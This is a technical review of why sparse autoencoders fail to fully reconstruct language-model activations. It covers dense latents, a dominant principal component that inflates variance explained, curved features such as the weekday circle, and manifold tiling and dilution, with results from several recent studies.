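An SAE needs no latents for a component that is identical on every token, because the decoder's offset b can supply it. If a component varies along one line, to both sides of its average, the SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions, since latent strengths usually can't be negative. One of the two is then active on nearly every token. If the component varies independently in r dimensions, the SAE needs about r active latents per token.

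Gurnee gave the example of GPT-2 small, which adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. These vectors span about 20 dimensions, so Gurnee reasoned that an SAE needs 20 active latents just to reconstruct the position accurately. An SAE could instead do this with one active latent by giving each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions its own. But this would use up 1,024 latents, and training on 128-token passages would leave out most of those positions.

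In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) treated GPT-2's first activations as the sum of a token part and a position part, and expected SAEs to learn separate latents for each. Later activations have about ten times the norm, so the original position vectors can account for little of the squared error there. But later activations still contain position information. In middle layers of eight models, Delisle and Tan could predict the logarithm of a token's position from the activation with an R² above 0.91. In GPT-2, the dominant direction alone gave an R² of 0.17 and the rest of the activation gave 0.83, so most of the position information lies outside that direction.

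Variation spread over hundreds of dimensions is even harder for a sparse code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed a simple model of activations on text that contains reasoning:

h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents differences in phrasing. It spreads evenly over n other dimensions with an average squared length of 1, and b scales it. The dictionary contains v₁ and a direction for each of those n dimensions, so any loss comes from the sparsity rule, not a bad dictionary.

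Suppose a and b are both 1, n is 1,000, and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 lowers every strength by λ/2, or 0.1. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, and so 81% of its squared length. The spread-out part has the same total size, but its strength in each direction is typically about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1. The bound proved by Ma and colleagues implies that at most 0.2% of the spread-out part's squared length survives.

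A TopK rule does better, but its share of the spread-out part is at most

(K/n) × (2 ln(2n) + 2)

For K = 20 active latents and n = 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 34%, and a direct calculation gives about 14%. To keep a fixed share as n grows, K has to grow almost in proportion to n. Widening the dictionary helps little, so this kind of variation could be the dense term in Engels and colleagues' accounting equation and part of the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula.

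Ma and colleagues built the model to explain why latents that seem to detect reasoning often detect particular words. Between 45% and 90% of such latents, depending on the language model and dataset, activated when they inserted a few tokens associated with those latents into text without reasoning. The result fits their model, but the experiment did not measure reconstruction error.

Real activations are also much easier to compress than g. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with a method that keeps the 64 largest principal components on each token. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, so this method applies the TopK rule from the model above to real data. In GPT-2, it left 36% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, while an SAE with 64 active latents left 14%. Much of that variance must therefore have structure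 that a learned dictionary can use, although the remaining 14% could still include spread-out variation.

### Dense latents

Some SAE latents activate on a large share of tokens, even though the sparsity rule is meant to make each latent activate rarely. Some researchers have added penalties to remove these latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that removing them is often a mistake. They call a latent dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens, and they studied mainly the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

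Their main evidence comes from retraining. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the model's last layer, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on the altered activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

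So the training procedure does not produce dense latents from just any data. But the experiment doesn't show what the removed subspace contained. It could have held noise, or many sparse features that the SAE had merged.

Most latents that activate on more than 30% of tokens come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 when both similarities are close to −1, and most of these latents had a product above 0.9 with another latent. We would expect such pairs if the SAE is using two latents to represent a line.

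They also sorted the dense latents by what they track:

| What the latents track | Where they occur | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 |
| The current topic within a text | Middle layers | Changing the latents changes the topic of generated text |
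| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers | Word class predicts activation with an AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) of about 0.8 |
| The first principal component | Many layers | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |
| Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers | Removing some of them changes how certain the predictions are |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens they promote or suppress most share a letter |

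The topic latents are unusual because they have no obvious fixed meaning. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair, then used another language model to judge which latent's examples the generated text resembled. The judgement was inconclusive in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction marks whichever topic is active, though it might also represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

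These categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real signals may not match individual latents, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct several signals that are always present together.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Massive activations, the extremely large activation entries mentioned earlier, usually occur on only a few tokens. Early MLP sublayers write them, and they cause later attention sublayers to attend heavily to those tokens. Delisle and Tan found that, as a result, the first principal component (PC1) holds 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have very long activation vectors, but these dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distance from the average.

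This distorts the fraction of variance unexplained. Split the error e into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to ‖e‖². Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it along PC1. Dividing by V gives

FVU_total = (mean squared error along PC1)/V + (mean squared error outside PC1)/V

The variance along PC1 is w₁V, and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁)V. Expressing each error as a fraction of its own variance gives

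FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and FVU_content ≈ FVU_total/(1 − w₁).

This approximation, given earlier, accounts for the figures for Qwen 2.5 7B. PC1 holds 99.888% of that model's variance (w₁), so only 0.112% lies outside it. A total FVU of 0.00037 therefore means that the SAE misses 0.00037/0.00112, or 33%, of the variance outside PC1. Halving this error would raise the reported variance explained only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

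Public SAEs vary in how much this affects them. For SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, the FVU outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total FVU. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the typical ratio was below 1.06, but it reached 1.25 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, both middle layers in Gemma Scope. Engels and colleagues found a floor in the error at the first of these layers and at a layer next to the second. Their floor may therefore be higher as a share of the variance outside PC1, although leaving out the start of each passage may have reduced the effect.

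### Many ways to rebuild one direction

One might expect an SAE to spend one active latent on PC1. Instead, it often spends nearly all of them. Suppose an activation is 10v, where v is the direction of PC1, and u is any direction perpendicular to v. Take two latents that are each 60° from v:

d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

The sum 10d₊ + 10d₋ is exactly 10v, because the parts along u cancel. This also works for any other u and many other angles. Training a TopK SAE does not favor a single latent along v over such a pair, as long as the SAE stays within its limit on active latents.

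Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents per model, about 1% of the live latents, that partly align with PC1 and together reconstruct it. They call these latents tiles. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents aligned at least slightly with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving about one for everything else the token contains. On ordinary tokens, the number aligned with PC1 was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

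Tiles also make unimportant directions look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the language model's loss rises when they set a latent to zero. In the example, removing d₊ leaves a squared error of 100, of which 75 lies along u, a direction the activation did not contain. Delisle and Tan took the 50 highest-ranked latents and removed only the part of each that lies outside PC1, one latent at a time. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the rise in loss in four models.

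Each training run finds different tiles. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that latents that fail to recur matter little to the reconstruction or the predictions. That finding may not hold for tiles, because they tested it by removing random samples of such latents, and tiles are a tiny minority. Their non-recurring latents were also active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, so failing to recur does not by itself indicate a dense component.

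An L1 penalty favours latents that align better with v, because the two latents in the example have a total strength of 20, while a single latent along v needs only 10. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the 50 highest-ranked latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6% to 95%. L0 and the error outside PC1 hardly changed.

However, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300 rather than simply replacing the tiles with one aligned latent. Of the partly aligned latents, 72% now recurred, compared with 3% before. Starting training with one latent along PC1 removed nearly all the tiles, but it raised the FVU outside PC1 from 0.149 to 0.165 and left fewer latents alive. Doubling the width left the number of tiles at about 64. Rebuilding PC1 more consistently therefore makes the latents easier to study but does not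 necessarily reduce the error.

### Training without the dominant direction

The more direct remedy is to remove PC1 from the SAE's input. In what they call a bypass, Delisle and Tan subtracted each activation's component along PC1, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back to the output. The table compares standard SAEs with bypass SAEs, both with 64 active latents. The last two columns show how much less the bypass SAE raised the language model's cross-entropy than the standard SAE did, and what share of the 50 highest-ranked latents recurred in other runs.

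| Model | Variance on PC1 | FVU outside PC1, standard | FVU outside PC1, bypass | Reduction in cross-entropy increase | Latents that recur, standard / bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.141 | 0.137 | 8% | 6% / 73% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.113 | 0.112 | 1% | 48% / 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.149 | 0.147 | 8% | 13% / 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.227 | 0.223 | 10% | 6% / 92% |
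| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.284 | 0.278 | 11% | 4% / 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.255 | 0.243 | 3% | 40% / 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.330 | 0.218 | 44% | 6% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.208 | 0.206 | 5% | 87% / 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.217 | 0.215 | 3% | 92% / 95% |

Qwen gained the most, probably because its tiles take up latents on ordinary tokens too. On its tokens with massive activations, the squared error outside PC1 fell to about an eighth. In the other models, at least 95% of the error outside PC1 remained, so the dominant direction causes little of that error, although it makes the error look small.

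The bypass helps most with choosing latents to study. Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five highly ranked latents. With the bypass, the success rate rose from 0% to 7% in GPT-2, 0% to 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 0% to 2% in Qwen, and stayed at about 64% in Gemma 2 2B. Leaving the tiles out of a standard SAE's ranking gave similar results (9%, 32% and 4% in the first three models), so most of the gain came from no longer picking tiles. Latents from standard and bypass SAEs were about equally good at classifying texts by topic or sentiment.

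Another remedy is whitening, which rescales the principal components so that their variances are more equal. On Qwen, it reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, compared with 38% for the bypass in the same test. Whitening also raised the total FVU to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. Yet the language model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstructions than with the standard SAE's, and almost as well as with the bypass. In a model like Qwen, a lower total FVU therefore does not always mean that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions better.

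### Does the model use the dense structure?

A dense component could be a signal that the model uses or noise that does not affect its predictions, and the component's variance does not show which. Researchers can find out by altering the component in the original activations, without an SAE, and measuring how much the predictions change.

Delisle and Tan did this for PC1 by replacing its value on each token with either its overall average or its average at that token's position. The table gives the cross-entropy.

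| Model | Unaltered | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

All five models depend on PC1. In the first three, though, supplying its usual value at each position is enough, so these models don't use the remaining variation from token to token. Braun and colleagues similarly found that altering a high-variance direction in GPT-2 matters little after the first token. In Pythia-1.4B and especially Qwen, the values on individual tokens matter too.

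Variance is also a poor guide to the importance of other components. Removing the second principal component raised GPT-2's cross-entropy to 4.219, left Qwen's almost unchanged at 2.575, and lowered Gemma 2 9B's to 2.665.

A single ablation can also miss indirect effects. The final layer of Gemma 2 2B has directions that barely change the scores of possible next tokens, so they look like noise. But before computing those scores, the model rescales the final activation based on its length. A large component in one of these directions makes the activation longer, which shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of a pair of dense latents in this layer, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, so the direction apparently regulates the model's confidence. Not all latents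 of this type had this effect.

A thorough test would therefore replace a suspected dense component, in separate runs, with its overall average, its average for the token position, and its value from an unrelated token. The last replacement keeps the component within its normal range, so a change in the predictions is less likely to come from an unfamiliar activation. As a control, the test should make the same replacements along random directions, with the changes scaled to the same size. If replacing the component affects neither the most likely token nor the model's certainty more than the control does, the model probably does not use the component.

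The same method works on the SAE's error. If the dense part of the error matters to the model's predictions, adding only that part back to the reconstruction should improve them. If adding it back lowers the FVU but leaves the predictions unchanged, reconstructing that part better would not make the SAE more faithful to the model.

### Testing for dense components

The easiest check is to report the FVU outside the dominant direction (PC1) alongside the total FVU. This requires no retraining and shows how much error PC1 masks, but not what causes that error.

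Delisle and Tan removed up to 50 principal components from Pythia-160M's activations and retrained the SAEs. The share of important latents that recurred rose from 4% to 86% after the first removal and then stayed between 74% and 90%, so the instability came almost entirely from PC1. They did not report how the reconstruction error changed. Removing components also reduces the total variance, so a fair comparison would measure every SAE's error in the same directions, those that remain after all the removals. If dense components were crowding out other features, that error should fall as more of them are removed.

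However, principal components are only a rough substitute for dense components. Sun and colleagues found that, apart from one pair aligned with the first principal component, dense latents had only small projections onto the top five. Removing those top components would therefore leave most of the dense signals in place.

A trained linear channel can find them more directly. It adds a dense term to the SAE's output:

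x̂ = Dz + b + UVx

The matrix V maps the activation to r numbers, and U maps those numbers back to the activation space. Both matrices are trained together with the SAE. The bypass is a special case with r = 1 and a direction fixed in advance. The channel that Deng, Jin and colleagues added for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had r = 24.

The channel carries r extra numbers per token, so a fair comparison gives the ordinary SAE r more active latents. Delisle and Tan made a similar comparison by cutting the bypass SAE to 63 active latents, and it kept 68 to 80% of its improvement outside PC1 on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99% on Qwen.

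If the channel outperforms the extra latents, that is evidence of a compact dense component, because a channel would not help much with variation spread over many dimensions. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, a 24-dimensional channel captures 2.4% of the spread-out part, whereas 24 latents chosen afresh for each token capture about 16%. If the extra latents outperform the channel, the error may still contain spread-out noise or sparse features that the SAE had no room for.

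Training such SAEs at several widths would also test the accounting equation. If the linear error that remains in wide SAEs comes from a compact dense component, the channel should remove most of it at every width. But a lower error would not mean we understand the activation better, because the part that passes through the channel would remain unexplained.

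## Do activations contain curved or multi-dimensional features?

Some features take up more than one dimension. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE can reconstruct a whole circle exactly with two active latents, or approximately with one, so a curved feature needs more latents in total or more active at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs spread such features over many partly redundant latents. How much reconstruction error this causes is unknown.

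### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order. Other groups produced similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

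Two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so a two-dimensional pattern may not be a single two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never occur together, such as dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility.

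Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use their circles to calculate days. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they answered 31 and 29 of 49 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the circular part of the starting day's activation with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

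The distance from the centre also varies, so the full shape is more like a cone than a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Reconstructing a circle

Suppose that a feature's values fill a circle of radius 1 evenly, and that an SAE has n latents in evenly spaced directions. If only one may be active, the best choice is the nearest. At an angle θ from that latent, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Since θ lies between −π/n and π/n, the mean squared error is

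(n/2π) × ∫ sin²θ dθ = 1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n)

The circle has a variance of 1, so this is also the FVU for the feature. With two active latents, the SAE can reconstruct every point exactly by combining the two nearest directions.

| Latents on the circle | Error, one active | Error, two active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
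| 16 | 0.013 | 0 | 1.01 |

Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, are therefore enough for a perfect reconstruction. An SAE that must limit how many latents are active can use one at a time instead, but it then needs many more latents in total to keep the error low.

The last column shows why an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when the error is already zero. With λ = 0.1, going from 4 to 16 latents lowers the penalty from 0.127 to 0.101. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle, the total loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. They call this use of many latents tiling, because each latent covers a small part of the feature manifold.

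Tiling becomes less efficient in higher dimensions. If a manifold has D dimensions, each of n latents covers a patch whose radius is proportional to n^(−1/D), so the squared error with one active latent is roughly proportional to n^(−2/D). Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents for a circle (D = 1) but 16 times as many for D = 8.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) argues that K active latents span a flat subspace of at most K dimensions, so any part of a manifold that curves out of this subspace ends up in the error. It found that error fell more slowly with SAE width in the layers where activations were most curved and had the most dimensions. However, its geometric measures vary together across layers, so the correlation does not show that curvature is the cause.

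Error from tiling is mostly nonlinear. For the evenly filled circle, the best linear map from the activation predicts only 18% of the error's variance with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 1.3% with 16. Under the accounting equation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark, nearly all of this error would therefore count as introduced error. But curved features with few dimensions do not easily explain the floor in nonlinear error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in Gemma 2 between 16,384 and about 1 million latents, a 64-fold increase. If the number of latents on a circle grew by the same factor, the circle's error would almost disappear. The error for a manifold with D = 20 would fall by only about a third, which is closer to a floor.

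### Do activations fill the space between the days?

Tiling causes error only for activations that fall between latents. If all the activations on the circle lay exactly in one of seven directions, seven latents could reconstruct them all with one active at a time.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found some evidence that activations also fall between the days. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this kind of shift but disputed the interpretation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported mostly Llama results.

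Clock times moved a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring's plane, derived from early and late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store the time of day outside the ring.

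When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. When the sentence favoured neither day, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. One latent per day could represent this just by activating less strongly.

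In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this shift, the typical distance between an activation and its day's average fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. If other latents reconstructed the shift, seven latents at fixed strengths would leave a squared error of about 5% of the squared radius, and adjusting the strengths would reduce it further.

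Gupta and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model is at different points on the ring. Small changes to the layer 2 activation had little effect on layer 28 when the activation was near one of the seven days, and more effect when it was between days. This resembles the activation plateaus described earlier and suggests seven separate states. This result is weaker evidence than the results on time and uncertainty, because nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. Part of the pattern also came from the model's output scores for the names of the days.

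A circular arrangement can also arise without a circular feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial "months", separate features whose chances of occurring rose and fell together around a cycle. The correlations between these features affected how the autoencoders arranged them. If a language model's months arise in the same way, they are twelve ordinary features with related directions, and an SAE needs only one latent for each.

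However, days and months are discrete, so they are unusually likely to form separate points. Gupta and colleagues did not test colour, temperature or age, which vary continuously.

### When magnitude carries the information

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation in which no feature has its own fixed subspace, unlike a circular feature, which lies in a fixed plane. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30.

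The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their state, gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred and used its magnitude to mark the position:

h ≈ s₁w(t₁) + s₂w(t₂) + s₃w(t₃) + …

Here w(t) is the direction for token t, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃, … get smaller along the sequence. If the first two scales are 1 and 0.1, the sequence "ab" becomes a + 0.1b and "ba" becomes 0.1a + b. Both lie in the same plane, and no direction in it stands for "the second token". To read the sequence, the network identifies the strongest token, removes it, and continues with the next. Csordás and colleagues call this encoding an onion representation.

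They tested it by replacing the token at a chosen position in the state. In the two smallest networks, replacement never worked when it assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, but adding the difference between two token directions, scaled for the position, worked in 83 to 87% of cases. Networks with 512 or 1,024 numbers in their state had a separate subspace for each position, and replacing these worked in 91% and 100% of cases, respectively.

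An SAE with one latent for a and one for b could reconstruct both sequences exactly, but only the latents' relative strengths would show the order. Training would also do little to preserve the weaker latent, because leaving b out of a + 0.1b causes a squared error of only about 1% of the squared length. That omission deletes the second token completely, so a low FVU would be especially misleading here.

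Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Onion representations also suit only information that the network reads back in a set order. The result disproves the claim that neural networks represent everything as directions, but there is no evidence yet that onion representations explain SAE errors in language models.

### Can common manifolds crowd out rare features?

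Even if an SAE reconstructs a curved feature well, the latents it spends on that feature are unavailable for others. Michaud and colleagues extended the allocation model described earlier to features that keep benefiting from more than one latent. The extended model has two exponents:

- α, as before, describes how quickly features become rarer: pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)).
- β describes how quickly extra latents help. With n latents, the loss on a feature is L(n) ∝ n^(−β).

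The SAE has N latents and chooses the numbers nᵢ that minimize the total loss, the sum of pᵢnᵢ^(−β). At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss by the same amount wherever it went:

βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)) = constant

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If γ is below 1, the sum of i^(−γ) grows without limit as the SAE adds features, so the most common features take up a shrinking share of the latents. If γ is above 1, the sum converges, and those features keep a fixed share.

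| | α < β | β < α |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents on the most common feature | Falls towards zero | Approaches a constant |
| Number of features with a latent | ∝ N | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | ∝ N^(−α) | ∝ N^(−β) |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents. Ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features, and halving the loss would require about a million times as many latents. Curved features would then cause the autoencoder to miss other features.

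One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single latent. They set α to 0.5 and β much lower. Of 100 million latents, about 97 million went to the manifold, and the SAE found only 3 million features. The calculation above gives nearly the same result for β = 0.05. At that point, adding another latent to the manifold reduces the loss by about as much as giving the 3-millionth feature its first latent.

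To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial spheres. For spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. The value of α is much less certain. One speculative estimate puts it between 0.07 and 0.34, assuming that features follow the same power law as the performance of language models of different sizes. If β is 0.05, the number of features found would grow as N^0.98 when α is 0.07, which is almost harmless, and as N^0.78 when α is 0.34.

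The strongest evidence against crowding out comes from spheres whose points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2. Adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. The SAEs had apparently learned two latents per axis, one for the positive direction and one for the negative, as in the circle with four latents. Real features probably vary in length too, since the circle of weekdays is part of a cone.

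A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold cannot pick out a narrow range of angles when activations vary in length. A latent that activates when x·w exceeds 0.9 covers angles up to 26° for activations of length 1 and up to 63° for length 2, and never activates for length 0.5. This applies to the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs that Michaud and colleagues tested, but a TopK SAE might still tile a cone, because it compares latents with one another, and doubling an activation does not change which direction is nearest.

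### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. The group has no more latents than the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- Shattering: different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
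- Dilution: many latents with overlapping ranges are active together, and no small group is enough.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Each of the three is compatible with a low reconstruction error.

The researchers first tested TopK SAEs on artificial data containing 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. The SAEs had 512 latents, with K between 3 and 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, the researchers picked a few latents and calculated how much of the manifold's variance those latents explained by themselves. Capture was best at a K of about 4. At lower values, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and at higher values the SAE used redundant latents. Four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, so an SAE with K = 4 cannot have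 reconstructed all of them fully, which means the K with the best capture is not the K with the lowest error.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. Most of the SAEs explained 84 to 89% of the variance. To obtain known manifolds, they used prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as a temperature, an age, a year or a colour.

No type of SAE captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising as the researchers added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions. They conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds across many latents. Expecting one latent per dimension is slightly too strict, because a latent's strength cannot be negative and so a circle around the origin needs at least three latents, but this would not explain a large excess.

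When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For days of the week, different latents responded to different days. These latents may match what the model represents better than a smooth curve does, especially if Gupta and colleagues are right about the days. Bhalla and colleagues did find that Llama's predictions changed smoothly when they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, but they did this in layer 19. Gupta and colleagues found that changes near the output look smooth even when the same changes in an early layer produce steps.

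Dilution may also explain why different SAEs learn different latents. A circle has no preferred starting point, so two SAEs can cover it equally well with different directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly across SAE types, but the latents' combined responses to a given manifold matched well.

### Finding the latents that share a manifold

Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. This can fail because latents that jointly capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of a manifold may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents activate together, using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets.

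They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fitted this formula for the probability of each pattern of active latents:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over all latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Accounting for the other latents removes indirect associations, such as when two latents are active together only because each tends to be active with a third.

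Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly at a K of about 8 to 16.

In Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is, separated the three groups best. Decoder similarity did not separate them. This test was small, but the full search also recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

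Bhalla and colleagues regard such searches as a workaround. Dilution, which they say affects most current SAEs, mixes positive and negative couplings within a group and makes the group harder to find.

### What each type of SAE assumes

An SAE's design limits which shapes a single latent can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these limits from the encoder function σ. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all others. For example, no flat boundary separates a cluster at (1, 0) from clusters at (0, 0) and (2, 0), because it lies halfway between them. A TopK latent is active when its pre-activation is among the K largest, which allows more flexible regions but assumes that concepts differ in direction. A fixed K also gives every token the same number of active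 latents, even when a token's features have many dimensions.

They tested the last point on five artificial clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded its number of dimensions. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at K = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance for nearly all of them. With a fixed K, error should therefore concentrate on tokens whose features have many dimensions in total.

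In a separate two-dimensional test, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a linearly separable cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) but never exceeded an F1 of 0.5 on a cluster that was not linearly separable. SpaDE, an SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed to handle both problems, detected both clusters perfectly. Its latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. Their strengths sum to 1, but the number of active latents can vary.

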